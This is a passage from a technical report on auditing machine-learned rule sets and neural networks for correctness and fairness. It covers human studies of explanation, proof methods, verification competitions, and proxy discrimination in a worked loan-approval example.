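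The number of rules was a poor guide to difficulty. The ancestor program has only four short rules, but it is recursive, and students got their lowest scores on it. The eight great-grandparent rules all follow the same pattern, so a reader who understands one can probably understand the rest. However, every student saw the programs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected these comparisons.

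### An invented chemistry problem

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as a question about which chemical reactions are exothermic, and Metagol, an ILP system, learned four rules for it from examples. The participants were 43 students who knew Prolog but not ILP.

One group of 22 students tried to work out the concept from the same examples, and only one wrote correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 on the seven questions. After they saw Metagol's rules, their average on a similar set of questions rose to 5.24 (p < 0.001). A second group of 21 did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and averaged 4.33, which wasn't statistically significantly different from 5.24.

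The fairest estimate of the explanatory effect is the difference between the two groups, 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 points out of seven, because the students who improved to 5.24 had already practised on the same kind of question. Even this may be slightly too high. If five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, as in the family experiment, guessing would get about 2.5 of them right. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions blank or answered "don't know", so part of the improvement may come from students attempting more questions.

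The rules clearly helped, but the students who had them still got between a quarter and two fifths of the questions wrong. They were reading four short rules and had studied the language they were written in. An auditor's interpretation of a program therefore needs checking as well.

### The study of sixteen people

Leech and colleagues cite a sixteen-person study on simulatability. According to their summary, access to a program let people simulate a concept they couldn't work out themselves. The number of participants matches a pilot study that Muggleton and colleagues ran with computer science students at Imperial College London. Those students answered questions about the family programs with pencil and paper, and thirteen got everything right.

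But the pilot had no group without the programs, and nobody in it tried to work out a concept from examples. Leech and colleagues describe a finding much closer to the result of the chemistry experiment, and they seem to have combined that result with the pilot's sample size. If so, the evidence comes from 43 people instead of 16, though all were students who already knew Prolog.

### Rules that made people worse

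Ai and colleagues tested whether learned rules could teach people to win a game. They first used noughts and crosses, but three trials with university students, schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the information. The researchers then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three copies of the same resource, and these winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

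An ILP system called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rule for winning in two moves is, in simplified form:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B),
              number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

A is the current board and B is the board after the move. A pair is two of the three places needed to win, with the third empty. So the player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. The rule for winning in three moves is much longer. The player creates one pair, the opponent replies, and the player must then have a move that satisfies the rule for winning in two.

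Participants saw pictures of the board instead of this code, with explanations in ordinary English that the researchers had adapted from the rules. The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose initial scores were close to average. Half of them trained on examples with explanations, and the other half trained on similar examples but saw only which moves were correct.

- **One move from winning:** the explanations made no significant difference.
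- **Two moves from winning:** people with explanations did better after training than people without them (p = 0.028).
- **Three moves from winning:** people with explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

The harmful result is a little less certain than its p-value suggests. Ai and colleagues seem to compare the group's performance before and after training, but they define a harmful effect by comparing people who had explanations with people who didn't. They also tested university students, but the performance analysis included only nine of them, two in the group without explanations, which was too few to confirm either result.

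Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to explain their moves. Nobody gave a high-quality explanation of how to win in three moves. Yet the students who had studied the rules chose correctly in 14 of the 19 moves they tried to explain. People can therefore choose correctly without being able to state the rule. This is a problem for auditors, who have to write down what a program does.

### The cognitive window

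To explain these results, Ai and colleagues propose a cognitive window, a range of complexity within which rules can help a reader. The window limits both the size of the program and the work needed to apply it.

The size limit assumes that people learn rules by searching through possible programs, much as an ILP system does, but can search only a limited number. The limit for a group of people is:

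```
B = m^n · p^((1+j)·n)
```

Here n is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can understand, p is the number of predicates, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and m is the number of meta-rules, which are templates for the form of a rule. MIPlain had four meta-rules. Ai and colleagues count two predicates and up to two conditions per rule, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 · 2³ = 32.

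They estimate n from how many rules of the three-move strategy people could describe. For the online workers n was about two, and for the students about four, which gives limits of 1,024 and about one million programs. The full strategy has seven rules after unfolding, which by the same formula gives about 34 billion possible programs. The theory predicts that rules beyond a group's limit will do harm.

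The other limit is on the effort needed to apply the rules. Ai and colleagues measure this effort by listing every atom that the program evaluates for a given question and counting the symbols in each. A predicate or variable counts as one, and a constant counts as its number of characters. They then compare the total with that of a program that uses the fewest predicates needed to solve the problem. If the learned program's total isn't lower, the theory predicts no benefit.

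This could explain why the explanations didn't help people who were one move from winning, since applying the learned rule took no less effort than looking for a winning move. When a win is two moves away, counting pairs saves the player from imagining every reply.

The window fits these results well, but that isn't strong evidence for it, because Ai and colleagues estimated the size limit from participants in the same experiment. The cost measure also doesn't account for the meaning of names. Replacing `settled` with `p17` in the loan program wouldn't change its cost, although meaningful names affected the results of the family experiment. Shortening `maya` to `m` would lower the cost without making the program easier to understand.

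### The order of teaching

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether people understand a complicated procedure better if they learn part of it first. They recruited 124 online workers and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. The participants learned to merge two sorted rows of fruit into one and to sort an unsorted row, using a balance scale to compare weights.

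About half the participants learned merging first, and the others learned sorting first. In each group, some people saw explanations of merging based on rules that an ILP system had learned, and others saw only examples. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, but they may have affected people's methods. Among the twenty people who learned merging first with explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled quicksort, an efficient sorting algorithm, rose from seven in training to thirteen in the test (p = 0.031). Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled merge sort rose from two to nine (p = 0.016).

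Ai and colleagues think learning merging first helped because it left a smaller program to learn. Their ILP system needed three rules for sorting if it had already learned merging, but five if it hadn't. Another possibility is that people who learned sorting second remembered it better, because everyone took the sorting test at the end. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't completely rule out such effects.

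This is still a reason to show reviewers definitions before the rules that use them. A reviewer who has already read that `settled` means living in d1 to d4 is less likely to misunderstand the `approve` rule.

### Explanations written by language models

Writing explanations by hand takes experts' time, so Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate it in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Their task was to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, which is the one that divides the possible fault locations most evenly. With eight possible locations, for example, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven provides 0.54 bits.

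An ILP system learned five short programs for this strategy. Language models specialised in code described what the programs do, another model combined these descriptions into an explanation, and other models scored the results. Human experts checked the highest-scoring explanations and chose which to use.

Participants trained on circuits with these generated explanations, with short explanations by experts, or with no explanations. They then chose tests in problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching ordered lists. The generated explanations gave no advantage over learning without explanations. The experts' explanations helped people who had performed better at the start. Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. Their language models are now old, and newer ones might write more useful explanations.

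The scores did not reliably indicate which explanations would help people. The models used as judges rated the generated explanations higher than handwritten templates from earlier experiments, partly because the templates had less context and detail. They also gave high scores to some explanations that failed to account for the circuit's structure. An auditor should therefore check a fluent summary of a logic program against the program itself, even if another model has rated the summary highly.

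### Applying rules and finding errors

The rules in these experiments were correct, so participants could do well by following them, but an auditor has to consider whether the rules are wrong. Someone who predicts that the loan program will approve maya and refuse noah has understood both decisions, but may not have noticed that the only relevant difference between the two applicants is where they live.

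None of the four ILP studies asked people to find an error or an unfair condition in a program, so they provide no direct evidence that reading a learned program helps people find one. Some of their results suggest that finding one might be difficult, because a reader can predict most of a program's decisions while misunderstanding what it does. In the family experiment, 46 of the 78 students gave the grandfather program a wrong name but still answered about 74% of the questions correctly.

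Average accuracy also hides rare errors. Suppose the loan program had another rule, which approved anyone whose guarantor worked for the lender and changed one decision in 200. A reader who overlooked this rule could still predict 99.5% of decisions correctly, which would be an excellent score in any of these experiments.

Names may also help in one task and do harm in the other. The names `father` and `mother` were accurate, so students could rely on them. No experiment tested a name like `settled`, which suggests something the definition doesn't require. The closest evidence comes from Gentili and colleagues' study, in which some people accepted "ancestor" as a name for "parent", but they were judging names, not looking for faults in a program.

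Research on other kinds of rules has also mostly measured understanding. Muggleton and colleagues describe two experiments. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared decision sets, whose rules can be read separately, with decision lists, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. People were three times as accurate at describing a class with decision sets as with decision lists. In a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people answered questions more accurately and quickly with decision tables than with the other formats tested. As Muggleton and colleagues describe them, neither experiment asked people to find errors.

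Explanations can make people less critical. Ai and colleagues cite a study in which people relied too much on an intelligent system even when its explanations were inaccurate.

A direct test of whether readable rules help people find errors would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant an error in a learned program, such as a wrong threshold or an unjustified list of districts, then give some people the program and its past decisions and others only the decisions. The difference in the share of people who found the error would measure the benefit of readable rules. The test would also need to include correct programs, so that someone who called every program faulty would not get a perfect score.

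### How many rules to give one reviewer

The estimates of two and four rules come from what people could describe after a short training session. An auditor can keep the program open and take notes, so the experiments don't establish a maximum number of rules for an audit. Earlier ILP work on chess endgames used a looser limit of about seven rules per definition, based on an old estimate of short-term memory capacity.

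A cautious approach would be to give a reviewer about four rules at a time, with every definition they use. The loan program fits in one batch. The 69 rules that Perreault and colleagues' networks learned from census data would need eighteen batches, and the rules are so long that even one rule might be too much to take in at once. Someone would also have to check how rules in different batches affect each other.

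The number of rules to review at once should depend on the kind of rules. A reviewer can probably read eight together if they differ in only one place, like the great-grandparent rules, but should read a recursive definition on its own. Conditions with `not` probably need extra time as well, because the reviewer has to consider every way of proving the part after `not`.

It also makes sense to use two reviewers. If each has a 60% chance of finding an error and they work independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one will find it. But the same predicate name could mislead both, so one could work from a copy in which neutral symbols replace the names of defined predicates. That copy would be harder to read, but its reader couldn't assume from the name `settled` that a predicate means a long stay at one address.

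Before the review, an auditor could ask each reviewer to predict some of the program's decisions, including a few that depend on rarely used rules. The auditor could also plant errors in a copy of the program and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only six out of ten, their failure to find a problem in the real program isn't strong evidence that it has none.

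## Testing and proving what the rule set does

Reviewers can miss a rule that rarely fires, so an auditor should also run the program on a sample of applicants to see whom it approves and how often it is right. A proof about the program covers only one property at a time, but it holds for every possible applicant, including kinds of people who aren't in the sample.

### Running the program on 200 applicants

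Suppose an auditor tests the loan program on 200 applicants who were not among the training examples. Half belong to ethnic group G and half to ethnic group H, and 90 of the 200 would repay a loan. The income rule approves people with a high income and a good record, and the guarantor rule approves settled people with a well-paid guarantor. The table counts anyone who satisfies both rules under the income rule.

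| | Approved | Would repay | In G | In H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 60 | 54 | 35 | 25 |
| Added by the guarantor rule | 20 | 15 | 18 | 2 |
| Whole program | 80 | 69 | 53 | 27 |

The program approves 69 of the 90 people who would repay, so it wrongly refuses 21. It refuses 120 people in total, and the other 99 would not have repaid. That makes 69 + 99 = 168 correct decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 84%. It approves 53% of group G and 27% of group H, a gap of 26 percentage points.

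The guarantor rule adds only a quarter of the approvals but accounts for 16 of the 26 points in this gap. It is also less accurate, since 75% of the people it adds would repay, compared with 90% of those the income rule approves.

If the lender deleted the guarantor rule, the program would lose exactly the 20 approvals in that row. If it deleted the income rule instead, the program would lose fewer than the 60 approvals in the income rule's row, because the guarantor rule would still approve some of those people. To see what each rule contributes, an auditor also needs to know how many people satisfy both rules.

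A rule that covers nobody in the sample may still matter. If it applied to 1.5% of all applicants, a random sample of 200 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Real lenders have a bigger problem because they rarely know whether the people they refused would have repaid. A lender's records would show 69 repaid loans and 11 defaults among the 80 approvals, but not that 21 of the people it refused would have repaid. The lender could find out more by approving a small random sample of the applicants its rules would refuse.

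### Deleting a condition and testing again

The auditor can now ask what the `settled` condition achieves by deleting it from the guarantor rule:

```
approve(A) :- guarantor(A,B), income(B,high).
```

The edited program approves 14 more people, all in group H. Five of them would repay, so the edit corrects 5 decisions and introduces 9 errors. The number of correct decisions falls from 168 to 164, which lowers accuracy to 82%. The approval rate for H rises to 41%, which reduces the gap to 12 points.

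The sample gives only weak evidence that `settled` improves accuracy. If each of the 14 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about 42% of the time. The evidence that it affects the gap is much stronger. If the extra approvals were equally likely to come from either group, the chance that all 14 came from H would be about 1 in 16,000.

Accuracy also treats a default and a missed customer as equally bad. Suppose the lender earns one unit from a repaid loan and loses four on a default:

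| Program | Approved | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Profit (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 84% | 26 | 25 |
| Without `settled` | 94 | 82% | 12 | −6 |
| Without the guarantor rule | 60 | 79% | 10 | 30 |

The least accurate program is now the most profitable. It also has the smallest gap, but only because it refuses 18 people in G and 2 in H whom the original program approved, and nobody in H is better off. An auditor should therefore report who gains and who loses from a change, along with the size of the gap.

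An edit to a program that contains no `not` is easy to check. Deleting a condition can only add approvals, so the auditor needs to re-run only the 120 people the program refused. Any earlier proof that a certain kind of applicant always gets a loan still holds, but the auditor has to repeat any proof that a certain kind never gets one.

Adding a requirement takes more care. Leech and colleagues describe editing as finding a program that has the required property, ideally with the smallest possible change, and point out that the smallest change is to add the requirement itself. This works only if the result is consistent. Suppose the lender adds a statement that nobody who is bankrupt gets a loan. If a bankrupt applicant has a high income and a good record, the existing rules approve the loan and contradict the new statement. The lender has to add `not bankrupt(A)` to both `approve` rules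 to make the program refuse that applicant.

### Proof by contradiction

Suppose the lender promises a loan to everyone who lives in d2 and has a well-paid guarantor. To prove that the program keeps this promise, an auditor can assume that it doesn't and look for a contradiction. The assumption is that there is an applicant c with a guarantor g, such that:

```
guarantor(c,g)   income(g,high)   lives_in(c,d2)   ¬approve(c)
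```

The symbol ¬ means that a statement is false, while `not` in a program means only that the attempt to prove the statement fails.

Resolution is a method for finding the contradiction. It treats every rule as a list of alternatives, at least one of which is true. The income rule becomes "approve(A), or A's income isn't high, or A's record isn't good". If one list contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution cancels the pair and joins what remains into a new list. When nothing remains, the lists contradict each other.

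```
1. ¬approve(c)                                 assumption
2. ¬guarantor(c,B) or ¬income(B,high)
   or ¬settled(c)                              1 and the guarantor rule
3. ¬income(g,high) or ¬settled(c)              2 and guarantor(c,g)
4. ¬settled(c)                                 3 and income(g,high)
5. ¬lives_in(c,D) or ¬established(D)           4 and the definition of settled
6. ¬established(d2)                            5 and lives_in(c,d2)
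7. nothing left                                6 and established(d2)
```

Since c and g could be anyone, the promise holds for every applicant.

A computer can always settle a question like this because only a finite number of constants can replace the variables. Here there are thirteen: c, g, `high` and the ten districts. The two `approve` rules have one and two variables, and the definition of `settled` has two, so replacing the variables in every possible way gives 13 + 169 + 169 = 351 rules without variables.

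Logicians call formulas that allow this replacement effectively propositional. Yang, Pîrlea and Sergey (2026), in *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP*, note that most tools for proving properties of distributed computer systems use this kind of logic or an extension of it, because an algorithm can always decide whether a property holds. The algorithm may be very slow, though. Leech and colleagues give a worst-case running time that is double-exponential in the size of the problem.

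### Proving that someone is never approved

The same method fails to prove that nobody gets a loan without either a good record or a guarantor, though this requirement seems just as simple. The auditor assumes that the program approves an applicant c who has neither. But no rule can cancel `approve(c)`, because both rules give conditions only for approving people. Taken literally, the rules are consistent with approving everyone.

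The auditor therefore has to add the assumption that the rules list every way to get a loan. The computer scientist Keith Clark showed in 1978 how to write this down, and his method is known as Clark's completion. It changes "if" to "if and only if":

```
approve(A)     ⇔  ( income(A,high) and good_record(A) )
                  or, for some B,
                  ( guarantor(A,B) and income(B,high) and settled(A) )

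settled(A)     ⇔  for some D, lives_in(A,D) and established(D)

established(D) ⇔  D is d1, d2, d3 or d4
```

The completion also includes the assumption that different names, such as d4 and d5, refer to different things. The auditor does not define `income`, `good_record`, `guarantor` and `lives_in`, because those facts vary between applicants.

If `approve(c)` is true, c has either a good record or a guarantor. Both contradict the assumption, so the requirement holds for the program. It may not hold for every loan if a branch manager can approve some by hand, because the rules then don't list every way to get one.

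The completion contains "for some B" inside a statement about every A, so it generally falls outside effectively propositional logic. If the program has no recursion, the auditor can avoid this by unfolding the rules for a single named applicant, as with c here.

Another way to express the same assumption is the least model. For a program without `not`, this is the set of atoms that the rules can derive from the facts, and everything outside it counts as false. The loan program gives the same decisions either way, but recursive programs may not. Suppose the lender used this rule:

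```
eligible(A) :- guarantor(A,B), eligible(B).
```

If ann and ben guarantee each other and no other rule makes either of them eligible, both are ineligible in the least model. The completion requires only that ann is eligible if and only if ben is, so it also allows both to be eligible. An auditor should check whether a proof tool uses the least model or the completion before relying on its answer about a recursive program.

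### Two applicants who differ only in district

An auditor can use a proof tool to check whether two applicants who differ only in where they live can get different decisions. The auditor describes applicants a and b, who have the same income, record and guarantors but live in different districts. The auditor should also specify that each has exactly one address. Otherwise, the tool could return a useless example in which someone has no address or lives in two districts.

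The auditor then assumes that the program approves a and refuses b. If a qualifies through the income rule, so does b, which is a contradiction. If a qualifies through the guarantor rule, b has the same well-paid guarantor, so the program can refuse b only if b lives outside d1 to d4 and doesn't qualify through the income rule. Nothing contradicts this. The answer is therefore yes, and the failed proof provides an example in which maya in d2 gets her loan but an otherwise identical applicant in d7 doesn't.

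A little algebra shows exactly when the district matters. Let I mean that the applicant has a high income, R a good record, W a well-paid guarantor and E an address in an established district. Then:

```
approve            =  (I and R) or (W and E)
if E is true       :  (I and R) or W
if E is false      :  (I and R)
district matters  ⇔   W and not (I and R)
```

In the sample, the last line is true of the 20 people the guarantor rule added and the 14 it would have added without `settled`, who together make up 17% of all applicants. Random test pairs could eventually have found an example like maya's, but they wouldn't have given this exact condition.

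No rule mentions ethnic group, which proves that two applicants who differ only in ethnic group always get the same decision. Yet the program approves applicants in G at almost twice the rate of those in H. These results are consistent because the proof covers only pairs of applicants with the same address. Among people in the sample who have a well-paid guarantor but no other way to qualify, everyone in G lives in an established district, while most of those in H don't. The proof can't show whether the district is a proxy for ethnicity.

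### Which mentioned features make a difference

If a program has propositional rules and no `not`, there is a quick way to find out which of its features can change a decision. Suppose the program contains these rules:

```
approve :- well_paid_guarantor.
approve :- well_paid_guarantor, established_district.
approve :- high_income, good_record.
```

The rule with only the guarantor condition subsumes the longer rule below it, because it approves everyone the longer rule approves. The auditor can therefore delete the longer rule without changing any decision. The district doesn't appear in the remaining program, so it never affected the outcome.

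Every feature that remains after an auditor deletes all subsumed rules can change a decision. The program approves an applicant who has only the features required by one of the remaining rules, but rejects the applicant if any one of those features is removed. If another rule still approved the applicant, its conditions would all be among the features left, so it would subsume the original rule, which the auditor would already have deleted. *Propositional Independence* (2011) calls a formula simplified when it depends on every variable that occurs in it, so deleting subsumed rules produces a simplified formula.

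The argument assumes that each feature can be present or absent regardless of the others, but everyone lives in exactly one district. If the list of established districts included all ten, none of the ten unfolded guarantor rules would subsume another, so every district would matter according to the test. This is true only for someone with no recorded address. Once the auditor adds the constraint that every applicant has an address, the district makes no difference.

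Conditions with `not` cause similar trouble:

```
approve :- well_paid_guarantor, established_district.
approve :- well_paid_guarantor, not established_district.
```

Neither rule subsumes the other, but together they approve everyone with a well-paid guarantor, wherever they live.

Finding out whether a feature matters is NP-complete when rules can contain `not`. A proposed answer is quick to check, but every known algorithm takes exponentially long in the worst case. For example, if we add the rule `approve :- x` to a long list of rules that contain `not` and don't mention x, then x matters only if there is at least one possible applicant the other rules don't cover. Finding such an applicant can be as hard as any NP-complete problem.

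*Propositional Independence* gives the corresponding result that proving a formula does not depend on given variables is coNP-complete. An auditor can show that a feature matters by finding one pair of applicants who differ only in that feature and are classified differently, but must rule out every such pair to show that it doesn't. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are 2^29 pairs to check, or about 537 million. Good solvers often finish quickly without trying each pair, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

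Software that removes redundant formulas can make mistakes. Yang and colleagues report that one tool for distributed systems sometimes discarded formulas it should have kept. After simplifying a program, an auditor should run the original and simplified versions on the same applicants or, better, prove that they always agree.

### Rules with variables and recursion

For rules with variables, the auditor has to use theta-subsumption, the test Popper uses to check whether replacing the variables in one rule can make it part of another. For example, a rule requiring A to have a well-paid guarantor B subsumes a rule requiring A to be their own well-paid guarantor, because A can replace B. Single conditions within a rule can also be redundant. If a rule requires `guarantor(A,B)`, `income(B,high)` and `guarantor(A,C)`, the last condition adds nothing, since C could be the same person as B.

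Theta-subsumption is also NP-complete, and a map-colouring puzzle shows why. Take a map and write a rule with a variable for each region and a condition for each border. This is the rule for a map with four regions and five borders:

```
p :- differ(W,X), differ(W,Y), differ(X,Y), differ(X,Z), differ(Y,Z).
```

Then write another rule whose variables stand for red, green and blue:

```
p :- differ(R,G), differ(G,R), differ(R,B),
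     differ(B,R), differ(G,B), differ(B,G).
```

The map's rule subsumes the colour rule exactly when the regions can be coloured with the three colours so that no two neighbours match. This map can be, with W and Z red, X green and Y blue. Deciding whether a large map can be coloured this way is an NP-complete problem. This difficulty won't matter in most audits, because the rules are short. The guarantor rule has two variables, so comparing it with a rule that has five variables and constants in total means trying at most 5² = 25 replacements.

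Recursion causes a more serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's new program always agrees with the old one. No algorithm can answer this for every pair of recursive programs. Oded Shmueli proved that this is true even in Datalog, a simple form of logic programming without data structures such as lists. The reason is that recursive rules can express the grammars that define programming languages, and no algorithm can always decide whether two such grammars allow the same sentences.

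| Question | Kind of program | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can this feature change a decision? | Propositional, unfolded, no `not` | Easy: compare each pair of rules |
| Can this feature change a decision? | Propositional, with `not` | NP-complete |
| Does this rule subsume that one? | Rules with variables | NP-complete |
| Do these programs always agree? | Recursive Datalog | Undecidable |

An undecidable question can still be easy to answer in a particular case. The auditor can also limit guarantor chains to three people, as before, and compare the unfolded programs. For any fixed set of applicants, the auditor can run both programs and compare their outputs.

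### Checking the same properties in a neural network

Neural network verifiers also look for a counterexample. The user gives a range for each input and describes the outputs that would break the requirement. The verifier then tries to find an input within those ranges that produces such an output, or to prove that there isn't one.

The small lego network, which adds two inputs and subtracts 1.5, is easy to verify. Suppose it must never predict "happy" for someone who doesn't enjoy lego. For such a person, the lego input is 0 and the other input can be anything from 0 to 1. The total is therefore between −1.5 and −0.5, which is below zero, so the requirement holds.

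For a deeper network, the verifier carries these ranges from layer to layer, but they can become too wide to prove anything. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives −1 to 1. The best tools track some of the connections between features and split the problem into cases when the ranges are still too wide. They often treat positive and negative values of a hidden feature separately, so n such features can produce up to 2^n cases.

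These tools have improved a lot since Leech and colleagues' survey, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 problem sets and 8 teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 problem sets and 11 teams. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by either proving the requirement or finding a counterexample.

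| Networks | Parameters | Requirement | Average time limit | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions) | 13,000 | Suitable advice over a range of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for similar sentences | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
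| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve, and the winner now often needs about two seconds. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny compared with VGG16, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved, partly because the organisers of that set left out the easy ones. The winner solved 38 of 60 problems in another set, which uses image classifiers trained to be easier to verify but also deliberately includes many hard problems.

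Most of these requirements are local, so proving that small changes to one photograph don't alter its class doesn't show that the same holds for the next photograph. But the proof about applicants in d2 covers everyone who lives there and has a well-paid guarantor. The ACAS Xu requirements are closer to this because they cover whole ranges of flight conditions, but its networks have only five inputs.

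Verifiers can also be wrong. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer requirements, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so the reported proofs need an independent check. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one for the winner.

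A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can verify. Anyone can already check the seven lines of the resolution proof by hand. Many network verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, although the computer running the network rounds numbers, which can change the result close to a decision threshold. The loan rules compare categories, so rounding can affect them only through the earlier code that classifies incomes as high.

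The question about two applicants is harder to answer for a network because it involves running the network twice. The competition's standard format couldn't express such questions until 2026. That year's new problems included fifty about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all fifty.

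Researchers who study fairness ask a similar question. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, use this definition of a fair classifier f:

```
f(x, s1) = f(x, s2)   for every x, s1 and s2
```

Here s1 and s2 are two values of a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and x is everything else about the person. Zhang and Sun cite a 2023 study by Biswas and Rajan, who tried to verify this for 25 classifiers. They found counterexamples for 19 and reached no answer for the other six, so they didn't prove that any of them was fair.

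Checking one person at a time is more manageable. *NNV3* (2026) reports results for two small networks trained on census data, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the sensitive attribute could change, the tool verified 87–89% of cases, in less than a second each. It verified fewer as the researchers allowed larger changes to the other features. If only the sensitive attribute changes and it has few possible values, however, an auditor could do the check without the tool by running the network once for each value.

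Zhang and Sun propose a way to train networks that are guaranteed to satisfy the definition. They start with a network that a verifier has shown to be fair, though often not yet accurate, and then train it while keeping it fair. But any network that fully satisfies the definition makes the same decisions as some classifier that never receives the sensitive attribute. A lender could get the same guarantee by leaving ethnicity out of the inputs, as the loan program does, and the gap between G and H could remain.

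For a problem as small as the loan example, an auditor may not need a verifier. If the data records only whether an applicant has a well-paid guarantor, a decision depends on three yes-or-no features and one of ten districts, which gives 8 × 10 = 80 possible applicants. An auditor could run all 80 through a neural network and see every decision it can make. But with thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion combinations.

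## What an audit can miss when rules are built to conceal a feature

A developer who wants to hide a feature's influence chooses the rules, the names and often the data that an auditor works with. The feature may have a harmless-sounding name, or the rules may leave it out and use a proxy that carries the same information. A condition that uses the feature may never fire on the audit data, or the program may be so complicated that nobody can work out what it depends on.

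No published study seems to have tested whether someone could hide a feature from an auditor in a program learned by ILP. Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2020) came closest in *Symbolic AI for XAI*, where they tested whether learned rules reveal a bias that nobody tried to hide. Using 24,000 invented CVs scored on merit, they compared the rules an ILP system learned from the fair scores with those it learned after men received a bonus. Conditions naming men made up 48.8% of the total weight of gender conditions in the rules learned from fair scores, and 78.1% in those learned from biased scores. The rules learned from biased scores also relied more on certain languages, which the dataset's creators confirmed they had linked to gender. But the learner could use gender directly, so the bias could easily show up in the rules.

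### A harmless name

A misleading name such as `settled` is the easiest of the four problems to deal with. If the lender hands over the background knowledge, an auditor can unfold `settled` and see the list of districts.

But unfolding stops at the base features. Suppose the developer's code used the applicant's address when producing `good_record(A)`. The logic program would look the same, and a proof about its rules would still be correct, but the address would affect decisions in a way the proof didn't cover. The auditor therefore has to test the whole process, from the raw application to the decision. The auditor could change only the address on some real applications and see whether any fact other than `lives_in` changes, or write separate code from the lender's definition of a good record and compare the results. Neither check is possible if the facts come from a credit agency that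 doesn't allow such tests.

### A proxy that carries the feature

No rule in the loan program mentions ethnic group, but `settled` holds for 90 of the auditor's 100 applicants in G and 30 of the 100 in H. Someone who guessed G for every settled applicant and H for everyone else would be right about 90 people in G and 70 in H, or 80% of the sample, compared with 50% by chance.

A feature can predict ethnic group without changing any decisions, so its predictive power alone isn't enough to show a problem. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by two properties of a computation inside the program: its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute, and it has a causal effect on the output. `settled` has both properties. It decides the outcome for 34 people in the sample, and guessing their group from `settled` is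 right for 32 of them (94%). The proxy is strongest among these people. One way to measure its effect is to give each applicant the `settled` value of a randomly chosen applicant, which would change about 8% of decisions.

An audit's result can depend on which computation the auditor tests. Datta and colleagues imagine a city with two mostly white postcodes and two mostly black ones. If a bank lends only in one white and one black postcode, an applicant's full postcode predicts their race, but whether they meet the bank's condition doesn't. Unfolding can have the opposite effect, replacing a condition that predicts the group with several that each predict it poorly. If the settled applicants were spread evenly over d1 to d4, guessing someone's group from whether they lived in d1 would be right only 57.5% of the time. An auditor who tested the four unfolded conditions separately might dismiss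 all of them, so it is safer to test `settled` as well.

Outcome statistics can fail to reveal a proxy. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that offsets its use of postcodes with other offers, so its approval rates don't differ by race. The bank's program still contains a condition that sorts applicants by race, and an auditor who can read the program can find it.

Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), gives an algorithm that finds every instance of proxy use in programs written in a simple language, and another that repairs them with little loss of accuracy. The guarantee applies to proxy use as they define it, and assumes that whoever runs the system provides accurate information and doesn't try to evade detection. An auditor who suspects concealment can't assume that. The auditor also needs to know which applicants belong to which group, and lenders often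 don't record this.

An auditor who finds one discriminatory pattern may have missed others. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules showing where a model discriminates. In a hiring example with a known bias, one rule recovered the path from ethnicity through college rank to the hiring decision. But in one test, the best of 95 extracted rules covered only 301 of 2,235 discriminatory cases.

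### Auditing for indirect influence

An auditor who can't read the program can still look for proxies. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, change the data until nobody can predict the protected attribute from it, and then see how much worse the model performs. For ethnic group and the loan program, the steps are:

1. Run the program on the original data and record its accuracy.
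2. Compare how each of the other features is distributed in G and in H.
3. Change as few values as possible so that the feature has the same distribution in both groups.
4. Check that the group is no longer predictable from the changed data.
5. Run the same program on the changed data, without retraining it, and record the drop in accuracy.

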